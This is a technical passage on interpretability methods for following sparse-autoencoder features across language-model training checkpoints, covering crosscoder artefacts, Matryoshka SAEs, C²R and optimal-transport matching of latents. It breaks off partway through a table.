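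A small example shows why the objective permits this. Suppose a feature with strength 1 fires on 100 tokens at an early checkpoint. By a late checkpoint, it has stopped firing on 20 of them and started firing on 20 others. If one latent represents the feature at both checkpoints, it minimizes reconstruction error by firing at 1 on the 80 common tokens and at 0.5 on the other 40. The dictionary could instead use a separate latent for each checkpoint.

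| Arrangement | Total squared error | L1 penalty, divided by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for both checkpoints | 20 | 200 |
| One latent for each checkpoint | 0 | 200 |

The separate latents remove the error without increasing the penalty, because the penalty applies to a latent only at checkpoints where its norm is above zero. Competition for a limited number of latents is mainly what discourages the split, so a wider dictionary makes the split more likely.

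A crosscoder can therefore show a death and a birth where separate dictionaries would not. In this example, the early and late firing patterns have an activation similarity of 0.8, so if separate dictionaries each captured the feature with one latent, one-to-one matching at a threshold of 0.5 would count it as stable.

### Artefacts of the L1 penalty

If the feature fires on the same 100 tokens at both checkpoints, the two arrangements have the same loss. Training an L1 crosscoder then doesn't favor a shared latent, except that sharing saves space in the dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this problem latent decoupling in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. In their case, a latent seems to exist only in the chat-tuned model, but other latents represent the same concept in the base model.

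They also describe complete shrinkage, where the penalty pushes a latent's decoder norm to zero in a model that still represents the concept. Suppose the latent's activation is 1 whenever the feature is present, and the feature has strength $a$ at a given checkpoint. The best decoder norm $n$ minimises $(a-n)^2 + \lambda n$, which gives

$$n = \max\!\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature with strength 0.2 at the early checkpoint and 1 at the late one has norms of 0 and 0.8. It looks entirely new, although it already had a fifth of its final strength at the early checkpoint.

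Shrinkage can also make a feature appear to be born later than it was. Suppose the feature's strength rises steadily from 0 at step 1,000 to 1 at step 11,000, then stays there. The strength reaches 30% of its maximum at step 4,000, but the norm doesn't reach 30% of its own maximum until step 5,400, when the strength is 0.44. Likewise, a feature that weakens would appear to die too soon.

Minder and colleagues correct this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which applies the top-k limit to a whole batch of tokens. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the size of an activation, so it doesn't shrink the norms of the latents that remain active. If an activation counts only once toward the limit however many checkpoints share it, decoupling uses up more of the limit. In the example with changing tokens, the shared latent fires 120 times, while the separate latents fire 200 times in total. The limit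 can still exclude very weak features.

Their evidence comes from chat tuning, so it does not show how often these artefacts occur between pretraining checkpoints. Complete shrinkage could be more common during pretraining, because features grow from nothing and many probably pass through a stage when they are weak enough to shrink to zero.

Ge and colleagues use $\Omega(u) = \tanh(u)$, which levels off for large contributions, instead of a pure L1 penalty, and add an extra penalty on latents that fire often. *Learning to Read Out* uses a similar penalty and notes that it does not push active contributions towards zero as L1 does. This should protect strong features, but $\tanh(u)$ is close to $u$ when $u$ is small, so in the shrinkage example a feature with strength below $\lambda/2$ can still settle at a norm of zero. The penalty also does not prevent splitting over time. With changing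 tokens, the tanh terms total about 159 for the shared latent and 152 for the separate ones.

### Pairs and triplets of checkpoints

*Crosscoding Through Time* uses an L1 penalty, so shrinkage and decoupling could both affect its results. It trains crosscoders with 16,384 latents on checkpoints of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. It selects checkpoints between which the models' grammatical accuracy or activations changed substantially. For Pythia-1B, these come after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement rises from about 50% at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion.

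The paper compares two ways of measuring how a latent's role is divided between checkpoints 1 and 2:

$$\mathrm{RelDec}_j = \frac{\|d_j^{(2)}\|}{\|d_j^{(1)}\| + \|d_j^{(2)}\|}, \qquad \mathrm{RelIE}_j = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_j^{(2)}|}{|\mathrm{IE}_j^{(1)}| + |\mathrm{IE}_j^{(2)}|} .$$

The first is the relative decoder norm, and the second is the relative indirect effect. Here $\mathrm{IE}_j^{(t)}$ estimates how much removing latent $j$ at checkpoint $t$ would shift the model's preference from the correct verb to the wrong one. For both metrics, a value near 0 means the latent belongs mainly to checkpoint 1, and a value near 1 means it belongs mainly to checkpoint 2.

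To test the measures, *Crosscoding Through Time* removes the ten most important latents for each task, one at a time, and compares the damage at the two checkpoints. The average rank correlation between the relative indirect effect and the ratio of damage was 0.945 for Pythia-1B and 0.952 for OLMo-1B. For the relative decoder norm, it was 0.787 and 0.843. The decoder norm's correlation was lowest on the earliest pair of Pythia checkpoints, where it averaged 0.710 and was 0.316 on one task. A latent can therefore have a large decoder norm at a checkpoint without mattering much to the task there.

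The indirect effect was likely to do better because it estimates the effect of the same ablation used to evaluate it. It also can't correct a false absence. Removing latent $j$ at checkpoint $t$ subtracts $h_j d_j^{(t)}$ from the reconstruction, so if shrinkage or decoupling has reduced the norm of $d_j^{(t)}$ to zero, removing the latent changes nothing, even if the model still uses the concept.

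One latent in the triplet with 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens may be an example. It fires on "man", and its relative indirect effects at the three checkpoints are 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. The middle effect may be low because the feature temporarily disappeared, because another latent represented "man" at that checkpoint, or because the model kept the feature but relied on others for verb agreement. A probe for "man" at the middle checkpoint would show whether the feature had disappeared.

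The paper also reports that language-specific latents in BLOOM-1B merged into multilingual ones. At 6 billion tokens, for example, the crosscoder has a latent for main verbs in English only, while later latents respond to similar grammar in several languages. For number agreement, the most important latents overlap more between languages at 341 billion tokens than at 6 billion, especially for languages in the Latin script. The model may have formed a common representation, or the dictionary may have switched from specific latents to a general one as their relative strengths changed. If a probe trained on English verbs at the early checkpoint also worked on French verbs, the common representation would have existed before the apparent merger.

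*Crosscoding Through Time* finds more dead latents when the checkpoints are further apart in training, but most of this effect comes from one pair.

| Model | Earliest pair | Middle pair | Latest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 9 (128M and 1B tokens) | 1 (1B and 4B) | 9 (4B and 286B) |
| OLMo-1B | 0 (2B and 4B) | 0 (4B and 33B) | 425 (33B and 3,048B) |
| BLOOM-1B | 6 (550M and 6B) | 8 (6B and 55B) | 12 (55B and 341B) |

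Relative distance between checkpoints does not alone explain OLMo's 425 dead latents, which are less than 3% of the dictionary. The number of training tokens grows 92-fold between the latest OLMo checkpoints, but it also grows 72-fold between the latest Pythia checkpoints, and the Pythia dictionary has only nine dead latents. Dead latents are less misleading in a shared dictionary than in separate ones. Because the checkpoints share activations, a latent that never fires is dead at all of them, so it reduces the dictionary's capacity but does not look like the birth or death of a feature.

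### Absorption with shared activations

A shared dictionary can still split month names into several latents or let a latent for "short" absorb part of "starts with S". A split that is the same at every checkpoint does not create a false change. With absorption, the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short" at any checkpoint, including those where the model had not yet learned a specific feature for "short".

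Suppose the feature "starts with S" has strength 1 at both an early and a late checkpoint, and the model learns a feature for "short", also with strength 1, between those checkpoints. The two features have perpendicular directions. The table gives each latent's contribution on the word "short".

| Arrangement | General latent, early and late | Specific latent, early and late | L1 penalty, divided by $\lambda$ |
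|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 3 |
| Full absorption | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1.41 | 2.41 |

Both arrangements reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the penalty favours absorption. Because the general latent is inactive, the specific latent has to supply "starts with S" at the early checkpoint too. Its early decoder norm is therefore 71% of its late norm, and the feature for "short" appears to have existed from the beginning. Absorption of this kind hides a real birth, unlike temporal splitting, which creates false ones. The cosine between the latent's early and late decoder directions is also 0.71, which a researcher could mistake for a rotation.

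The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues have a partial safeguard. A latent counts as active at a checkpoint only if $h_j\|d_j^{(t)}\|$ exceeds a learned threshold, so it can fire at one checkpoint and not at another. But the threshold mainly removes weak activations where the norm is small. It can't make a general latent fire on "short" at the early checkpoint if the shared encoder has set that latent's activation to zero.

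Shared activations also prevent a latent's firing pattern from changing freely over time. Xu and colleagues' latent for "firm" fired on both senses of the word at first and only on companies later. A crosscoder would usually need several latents to represent such a change accurately, with some fading as others grow. Apart from differences caused by the threshold, each latent's strongest examples are the same at every checkpoint, so a consistent description of the latent is not evidence that the feature kept its meaning.

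Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to combine unrelated features in one latent, because their different firing patterns would interfere with reconstruction. The argument is convincing for features that fire on different tokens. But one latent can represent an early and a late feature that fire on the same tokens, because its decoder directions at the two checkpoints can be entirely different.

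### The effect of width, sparsity and checkpoint choice

*Learning to Read Out* most clearly tests how dictionary settings affect when features seem to emerge and decay, though it uses rows of the unembedding matrix instead of activations. It classifies latents by their norm curves as early-decaying, persistent or late-emerging, and puts the rest in two smaller categories. The table compares dictionaries trained on the same 32 checkpoints of each model.

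| Model | Width | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 0.3 | 45.6–46.1% | 0.5–0.9% | 52.5–53.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.8 | 6.8% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 8,192 | 0.3 | 41.4% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.3 | 24.1% | 64.4% | 11.4% |

The ranges in the first row cover five random seeds, and the results differ little between them. But with a heavier penalty, most latents for the same model became persistent, though that dictionary was also trained with an auxiliary loss for dead latents. A researcher who varied only the seed would wrongly conclude that these shares were a robust property of the model.

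In Pythia-1B, tripling the dictionary width nearly tripled the share of persistent latents. The repeated-text example suggests the opposite effect, since a wider dictionary there split one concept among more short-lived latents. The two studies fit dictionaries to different data, and the repeated-text result covers only one concept, so neither supports a general rule about width.

The choice of checkpoints also affects how many latents appear to decay early. When *Learning to Read Out* fitted a Pythia-1B dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share of early-decaying latents fell from 24.1% to 0.02%. Removing the steps before 256 from the original dictionary's curves, without refitting, gave a share of 25.4%. The drop therefore came from excluding the earliest checkpoints when fitting the dictionary. This helps to explain why OLMo-2-7B, whose public checkpoints start at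 step 150, appeared to have few early-decaying latents.

The timing of the matrix's early reorganisation was much more stable. It fell in the same window in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different seeds, widths and penalties, and in an adjacent window in the other. Conclusions about when the whole dictionary changes most seem more reliable than counts of how many latents persist or die.

A shared dictionary also appears to need fewer active latents than separate SAEs to explain a similar share of the variance. On Pythia-160M, a shared dictionary of 8,192 latents explained 77.6% of the variance using about 204 active latents per row, while separate SAEs explained 73% to 82% using 925 to 1,150. The shared dictionary has 403 million parameters, about the same as the 32 separate SAEs combined. However, the separate SAEs were trained for only a third as many passes through the data, so sharing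 may not account for all of the difference in sparsity.

The shared dictionary also worked on eight checkpoints it was not trained on. *Learning to Read Out* built encoders and decoders for them by interpolating between neighbouring checkpoints, and explained variance fell by at most about one percentage point. This suggests that the dictionary captures gradual changes in the matrix instead of memorising individual checkpoints. But all eight come from step 10,000 or later, so the test does not cover the period of fastest change.

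### Testing for false changes

To run the same-checkpoint control on a crosscoder, researchers can supply two copies of one checkpoint as if they were different, but they should give each copy different starting weights. Ge and colleagues start every checkpoint's encoder and decoder from identical matrices. If the two copies started that way, their identical activations would produce identical updates, and their weights would never diverge. The control would then show no false births, even if the objective allowed one feature to occupy two latents. Researchers should also repeat the test at several widths and penalties.

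Researchers can also look for features that move from one latent to another between real checkpoints. When a latent's norm falls to zero, they can search for latents whose norms rise at about the same time, then compare decoder directions across the transition and firing patterns on the same text. Ge and colleagues ran such a search for repeated text, using decoder directions. Repeating it for every latent that seems to die would show how often the feature has moved to another latent. For known properties such as first letters, training a probe at each checkpoint is a more direct test.

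## Matryoshka dictionaries

Warm starts and crosscoders make it easier to follow a latent over time, but a specific latent can still take over part of a general one. Matryoshka SAEs address this by changing the training objective. They nest dictionaries of increasing size inside one another, so a small set of latents must reconstruct every input without the rest. If this keeps general latents intact at every checkpoint, they should be easier to match.

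Noa Nabeshima published an early version of Matryoshka SAEs in 2024. A week later, another group posted its own version under the same name, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, and noted that the two projects were independent. In March 2025, Nabeshima joined Bart Bussmann and colleagues in publishing a fuller study, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

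### Nested prefixes and the summed loss

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE, but the order of its latents matters. Before training, the researcher chooses a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = m$, where $m$ is the full dictionary width. The first $m_i$ latents form a prefix, which has to reconstruct the activation vector alone:

$$\hat{x}_i = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} h_j(x)\, d_j .$$

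Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_i\|^2 ,$$

plus an auxiliary loss for dead latents. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, with BatchTopK to limit the number of active latents. The SAE computes its activations once, and each smaller reconstruction leaves out the latents beyond its prefix. The first 2,048 latents therefore contribute to all five reconstructions, and the last 34,816 contribute only to the largest. Below, a level means the latents that one prefix adds to the next smaller one.

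The first-letter proof helps explain why this discourages absorption. In that proof, the child latent for "short" takes over a share $\delta$ of the parent feature "starts with S", and the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$. An ordinary SAE's only loss on "short" is the penalty $\lambda(2-\delta)$, which is lowest at full absorption ($\delta = 1$).

Now suppose the smallest prefix contains only the parent latent. Its reconstruction of "short" lacks the child feature and a share $\delta$ of the parent feature, so its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. Adding an L1 penalty for each prefix gives a total loss of

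$$1 + \delta^2 + \lambda(3 - 2\delta),$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$ for penalties up to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the parent latent fires at 0.9 on "short" instead of 0. The child latent can't compensate for the parent's exceptions in the smallest reconstruction because it isn't there.

This calculation assumes that the latents keep the directions used in the proof. Under that assumption, nesting reduces absorption but does not fully remove the incentive for it. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, but silencing the parent latent allows another latent to be active instead. Absorption then lowers the summed error only if the other latent reduces it by more than silencing the parent increases it.

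### Evidence from finished models

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. Each feature had its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. They compared an ordinary SAE with a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children were present. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing in these cases, and it recovered the tree almost perfectly.

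They then trained a Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents on the small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary for that model, the latent for female words had stopped firing on some uses of "Lily" and "Sue". The Matryoshka dictionary had separate latents for both names, but its general latent for female words still fired on them. Its average sparsity matched that of the ordinary dictionaries.

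The largest experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 500 million training tokens. The table gives the results for about 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The loss of two percentage points in variance explained is expected, because absorption and splitting let a dictionary reconstruct more with fewer active latents. With more active latents per token, the Matryoshka reconstructions preserved the model's predictions about as well as the ordinary ones. Training the Matryoshka dictionaries took about 50% longer. Their latents shared less information. In a separate test with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder directions, compared with 55%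 for BatchTopK.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, independently repeated the comparison on the same layer with 100 active latents per token and five seeds. Matryoshka again had less absorption, with a rate of 0.04 against 0.19 for BatchTopK. But BatchTopK needed only 1.10 latents per letter, against 1.07 for Matryoshka, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The large reduction in splitting may therefore be limited to very sparse dictionaries.

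Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other types on models whose features researchers knew independently. Bussmann and colleagues checked how well the latents corresponded to properties of the board in models trained only on chess or Othello games. Matryoshka SAEs performed about as well as other types when few latents were active, and slightly worse when more than about 150 were. The researchers point out that 150 is a large number for a chess model with only 512 dimensions.

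### Matching one level at a time

No study appears to have trained nested dictionaries on successive pretraining checkpoints. The benefits for matching described here are therefore inferred from results on single models.

The procedure would be simple. Researchers would train a Matryoshka SAE with the same prefix sizes on each checkpoint, match the latents of the first level one to one, and then do the same for each later level. Suppose that both dictionaries have a first-level latent that fires with constant strength on all month names. Later levels contain more specific latents. At the earlier checkpoint, there are four of these, one for each season. At the later checkpoint, there are three, for month names in dates, financial reports and news stories. If all the seasons and contexts are equally common and independent of each other, a season latent and a context latent share one twelfth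 of the month tokens. Their activation similarity is

$$\frac{1/12}{\sqrt{1/4}\,\sqrt{1/3}} \approx 0.29 .$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the result is:

| Level | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All month names | All month names | 1 stable |
| Later | Four seasons | Three contexts | 4 deaths, 3 births |

Two ordinary dictionaries could contain the same seven specific latents between them without the general one. Matching would then yield four deaths, three births and no stable features, as if the model had replaced its representation of months. The Matryoshka dictionaries preserve the evidence that the model has a general feature for months at both checkpoints, but they don't show whether it has changed how it distinguishes one month name from another.

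Restricting matches to one level can also prevent a wrong match. Suppose absorption has removed 35% of the later month latent's energy, while one of its children covers 70% of the month tokens. The earlier month latent has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{0.65} \approx 0.81$ with the later one and $\sqrt{0.70} \approx 0.84$ with the child. Nearest-neighbour matching over the whole dictionary would wrongly pair it with the child, but matching within the first level would pair it with the later month latent.

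Reporting a separate match rate for each level is also useful, because the first level is usually a small part of the dictionary. The next table uses invented figures for a dictionary with 100 latents in its first level and 900 in the others. The last column divides the match rate between checkpoints by the control rate.

| Latents | Match between checkpoints | Match in the control | Estimated persistence |
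|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 70% | 90% | 78% |
| Other levels | 40% | 42% | 95% |
| Whole dictionary | 43% | 47% | 92% |

The figures for the whole dictionary suggest that little has changed, but those for the first level suggest that more than a fifth of the general features are new. The low match rate in the other levels is almost entirely due to the dictionaries themselves.

First-level latents probably match better across seeds than the rest. Bussmann and colleagues found that early latents fire more often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, on GPT-2, latents that reappear across seeds also fire more often. Narrow dictionaries also tend to match each other better than wide ones do. This evidence is indirect, so a checkpoint study should measure the control rate for each level.

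To describe how a general feature divides, researchers also need to know which later latents are its children. Decoder cosine is a poor guide in a Matryoshka dictionary, because the general latent already supplies the common direction and its children need only supply what is specific to them. Firing patterns are more useful. To link latents across ordinary dictionaries of different sizes, Bussmann and colleagues computed Bricken and colleagues' masked similarity only on tokens where the narrower latent fired, scaled it by the ratio of the latents' maximum activations, and required a score of at least 0.6. Some narrow latents had several parents by this test, but the published diagrams keep only the best match. A checkpoint study should keep all of them, because a small change in the scores could otherwise make a child appear to move from one parent to another.

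*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compares nested training with pruning an ordinary SAE to a subset of its latents. Pruning could provide nested levels for dictionaries already trained on checkpoints. But it would not fix absorption, because a general latent that does not fire on "short" in the full dictionary still does not fire on it after pruning.

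### Hedging in the inner prefixes

A prefix of 2,048 latents acts as a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging, the mixing of correlated features in one latent. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

They demonstrate this with a parent feature present on 25% of inputs and three child features, each present on 15% of the parent's inputs. The inner prefix contains a single latent. When they trained this latent only on the inner reconstruction, it included a positive component of each child. When they removed the inner reconstruction from the loss, absorption gave the latent's encoder a negative component of each child. With a weight of 0.25 on the inner reconstruction, the two effects nearly cancelled and the SAE learned the features almost perfectly.

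The right weight depends on the features, which can change during training. If the child features grow stronger, an inner latent's decoder direction can shift towards them, as the single latent's did in the earlier hedging example. Matching by decoder cosine may then count a false death.

Chanin and colleagues also tested different weights on Gemma 2 2B, using five prefixes from 128 to 32,768 latents. They gave the full reconstruction a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step down to a smaller prefix. With a constant of about 0.75, the Matryoshka SAE did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on three measures, including splitting, and absorption remained low. They do not expect any single set of weights to balance hedging and absorption for every feature.

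Bussmann and colleagues recommend equal weights after testing a version that weights each reconstruction by the number of latents it adds. This version preserved the model's predictions better but had more absorption. With their usual prefix sizes, its weights would roughly halve at each step towards the smallest prefix. Chanin and colleagues got good results with a gentler decline, multiplying the weight by 0.75 at each step, so the two findings are compatible. A checkpoint study could test whether its main conclusions hold under several weightings.

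### Latents that share a level or change level

Nesting protects a general latent from absorption only by latents in later levels. If "starts with S" and "short" enter the dictionary at the same level, every reconstruction that includes one includes the other, and the incentive for full absorption returns. This could affect much of the dictionary, because the last level in the main Gemma experiment contains 53% of all latents, with no nesting among them.

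Bussmann and colleagues found slightly less absorption with ten levels than with five, but the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions much less well and the latents were harder to interpret. With three levels, the reconstructions preserved predictions better, but absorption increased. They also tried drawing new prefix sizes at random for each training batch, so that a prefix boundary sometimes falls between any given pair of latents. The results were similar to those for fixed sizes or slightly worse, and random sizes leave no fixed levels to match across checkpoints.

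Nothing in the model determines where one level ends and the next begins. The smallest prefix had 2,048 latents in Bussmann et al. and 128 in Chanin et al., so "first level" refers to quite different sets of latents. Researchers should use the same prefix sizes at every checkpoint, but this doesn't ensure that a feature stays in the same level.

A feature's level depends partly on how much it helps reconstruct the activations compared with other features. Suppose the first level has 100 latents, and the model learns ten general features that are more useful than the ten weakest in that level. The ten weakest move to the second level. If researchers match each level separately, they will count ten real births and ten false deaths in the first level, and ten false births in the second. They would make the same kind of mistake if an old feature became more common and moved from the second level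 to the first.

Researchers can avoid much of this error by matching latents within each level first, then searching the whole dictionary for partners for the remaining latents. They should record a match in another level as a change of level, not a birth or death. Such a change may show that a feature has become more or less important for reconstruction. The same-checkpoint control should use the same two-step search, because a feature near a boundary between levels could fall into different levels under different seeds.

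### Instability between training runs

Neither Bussmann and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report how often individual Matryoshka latents match across seeds. The absorption rate was fairly consistent across Jin and colleagues' five runs, at 0.036 with a 95% interval of ±0.007, but dictionaries with different latents can have the same rate. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue that studies should report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

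*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes Matryoshka latents as still redundant and unstable. Latents within a prefix can overlap, and the most useful latents can differ between runs and between sparsity levels. Martin-Linares and Ling developed a procedure to find a core of latents that remain useful through repeated training.

They start with a public Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent $j$ in the smallest prefix, they estimate its effect on the model's loss at token $s$ as

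$$|h_j(s)\; g_s \cdot d_j| ,$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation vector, and $d_j$ has length one. They score each latent by a high percentile of this value over many tokens and keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. They then train a new Matryoshka SAE that starts with the encoder directions of these latents and keeps them fixed. Everything else starts afresh, including the decoder.

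After seven such cycles, only 197 latents from a dictionary of about 65,000 were selected in both of the last two cycles. This is not a match rate between independent dictionaries. Copying the encoder directions makes it easier for a latent to persist, but a latent can also lose its place because others score higher, even if it still represents the same feature. The result does suggest that the set of most important latents changes considerably between runs.

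Stability also depended strongly on sparsity. With 20 to 80 active latents per token, few selected latents carried over from one cycle to the next. Many more did with 160 or 320, and training failed with 640. Stecher and colleagues used 32 active latents per token for their Pythia checkpoints, within the range where Martin-Linares and Ling found little carryover. Nesting alone might therefore do little to stabilise dictionaries this sparse, though Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M are much smaller than Gemma 2 2B.

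A control with random directions is evidence that the 197 latents are useful. When Martin-Linares and Ling fixed the same number of random encoder directions, the new SAE almost stopped using them during training, but it continued to use the selected latents.

Fixing the same core at every pretraining checkpoint would work only if the encoder directions meant the same thing at each one. A rotation of the activation space between checkpoints would break that assumption. Even on one model, fixing the encoder directions doesn't fully determine what the latents do. Martin-Linares and Ling note that retraining a latent's offset and decoder direction can still change its threshold, firing rate and contribution to the reconstruction.

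### Penalising inconsistent latents with C²R

Cross-sample consistency regularisation (C²R) targets splitting and absorption without dividing the dictionary into levels. Jin and colleagues argue that both problems arise because ordinary sparsity penalties treat each token separately. These penalties don't encourage the SAE to use the same latent for a feature on every token.

For each latent $i$, they find the latent $n(i)$ with the most similar decoder direction and add the penalty

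$$\rho_i^2\,\big(\|H_i\| + \|H_{n(i)}\|\big),$$

averaged over all latents. Here $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. $H_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ on every token in a batch, and $\|H_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose a parent feature occurs on 100 tokens in a batch, a perpendicular child feature occurs on 20 of those tokens, and both have strength 1. The table compares the L1 penalty with the sum of the two norms, before multiplying by $\rho_i^2$. The last two rows leave out the child feature and consider splitting alone.

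| Arrangement | L1 penalty | Sum of norms |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child latents, no absorption | 120 | 14.5 |
| Parent and child latents, full absorption | 108 | 15.3 |
| One latent for all 100 tokens | 100 | 10.0 |
| Two latents for 50 tokens each | 100 | 14.1 |

The L1 penalty is lower with absorption and unchanged by splitting, while the sum of norms is higher in both cases. The factor $\rho_i^2$ increases this difference. It is 0 for the parent and child latents without absorption, 0.5 with full absorption, and 1 for two latents that split a feature and share its direction. It also keeps unrelated latents from being merged, because their directions are usually almost perpendicular.

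The sum of norms doesn't always favour the complete absence of absorption. In the example, it is lowest when the child latent takes over a third of the parent's activation on the shared tokens. In general, the sum rises with absorption only once the share taken over exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}},$$

where $A$ is the parent's energy on tokens without the child, and $B$ is the energy of the child feature itself. Jin and colleagues examined 4,555 pairs of latents that showed absorption and found that 88.1% exceeded this limit. The factor $\rho_i^2$ should help with the others, because it falls towards zero as the directions become perpendicular.

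The next table shows the main results of the five-seed comparison on Gemma 2 2B. OrtSAE is a related method that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of activations. Deleting the layer's activations makes the model's predictions worse, and the last column gives the share of that damage avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead.

| Dictionary | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Average highest decoder cosine | Predictions preserved |
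|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 96.2% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 96.0% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 96.2% |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 96.3% |

C²R reduced absorption by about two thirds without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka's absorption rate was lower still in Jin and colleagues' figures, although they describe C²R's as the best in this comparison. Matryoshka also had the lower rate on Llama 3 8B, at 0.035 compared with 0.041 for C²R. On Qwen3-8B, C²R had the lowest rate, but even BatchTopK's was below 0.01. C²R also preserved predictions only slightly better than Matryoshka, by 0.3 percentage points on Gemma.

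C²R may be easier to add to an existing checkpoint study, because it works with the top-k SAEs that Stecher and colleagues used. In one such SAE on Gemma 2 2B, it lowered the absorption rate from 0.268 to 0.075 and the number of latents per letter from 1.35 to 1.08. But it doesn't separate general latents from specific ones, so it can't provide a match rate for each level. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that it might suppress a real feature whose direction is close to another's.

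The strength of the penalty also depends on how often and how strongly latents fire. If a pair of related features becomes more common during training, C²R will push their latents apart more strongly at the later checkpoint, even with identical settings. C²R also encourages consistency only between tokens within one dictionary. Two C²R dictionaries could each represent months without any absorption and still divide them differently, one by season and the other by context, so C²R needs the same-checkpoint control as much as any other SAE does.

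## Matching one latent to several

When two dictionaries divide month names differently, one-to-one matching leaves some latents with a worse partner or none. Paulo and Belrose saw this when they compared one-to-one matching by the Hungarian algorithm with nearest-neighbour matching. Latents had a closer partner under nearest-neighbour matching when the Hungarian algorithm had assigned their best match to another latent.

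Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, use nearest-neighbour matching, which they call semi-matching. Each unit is matched to only one partner, so the result depends on the direction of the search. Five specific month latents can all match the general month latent, but a search from the general latent finds only one of the five.

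*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) lets a unit in one network split its match among several units in the other. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move goods from one set of warehouses to another. Each of the $N_x$ units in one network sends out $1/N_x$ of the goods, and each of the $N_y$ units in the other receives $1/N_y$.

These equal weights cause mismatches when a latent splits. Suppose dictionary A has one latent each for numerals, commas and month names, while B has the same numeral and comma latents but five latents for months. Each latent in A sends out a third of the total weight, but each in B can receive only a seventh. The numeral latent can therefore send only 43% of its weight to its exact copy, and the other 57% has to go to month latents.

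### Energy, transport plan and cost

Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting each latent by its energy,

$$w_j = \mathbb{E}[h_j^2], \qquad a_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_\ell w_\ell} .$$

The energy $w_j$ is the mean squared length of the vector that latent $j$ adds to the reconstruction, and $a_j$ is the latent's share of its dictionary's total energy. $b_k$ is the corresponding share for latent $k$ in the other dictionary. In an idealised split, each token belongs to only one child latent, so the children's energies add up to the parent's.

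The transport plan is a table $P$ in which $P_{jk}$ is the energy assigned from latent $j$ to latent $k$. It has to assign all the energy on both sides:

$$\sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \qquad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k .$$

Many tables satisfy these conditions. Suvorikova and colleagues choose among them with a cost based on activation similarity,

$$c_{jk} = 2\big(1 - \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k)\big), \qquad D = \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\, c_{jk} .$$

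The cost of a pair is 0 if the two latents always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. The total cost $D$ measures how much the dictionaries differ and is an exact sum of contributions from individual latents.

The plan also gives two fractions for each pair. $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the fraction of latent $j$'s energy that goes to $k$, and $P_{jk}/b_k$ is the fraction of latent $k$'s energy that comes from $j$. They can be very different if one latent has much more energy than the other.

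### A split in five

Suppose the latent for numerals has 50% of the energy in dictionary A, the one for commas 40% and the one for month names 10%. Dictionary B has identical latents for numerals and commas but five latents for months, each for a different kind of text. The table shows how the optimal plan matches A's month latent to the latents in B.

| Month latent in B | Fraction of the parent's energy | Activation similarity | Cost | One-to-one label at 0.5 |
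|---|---|---|---|---|
| In dates | 24% | 0.49 | 1.02 | Born |
| In news | 22% | 0.47 | 1.06 | Born |
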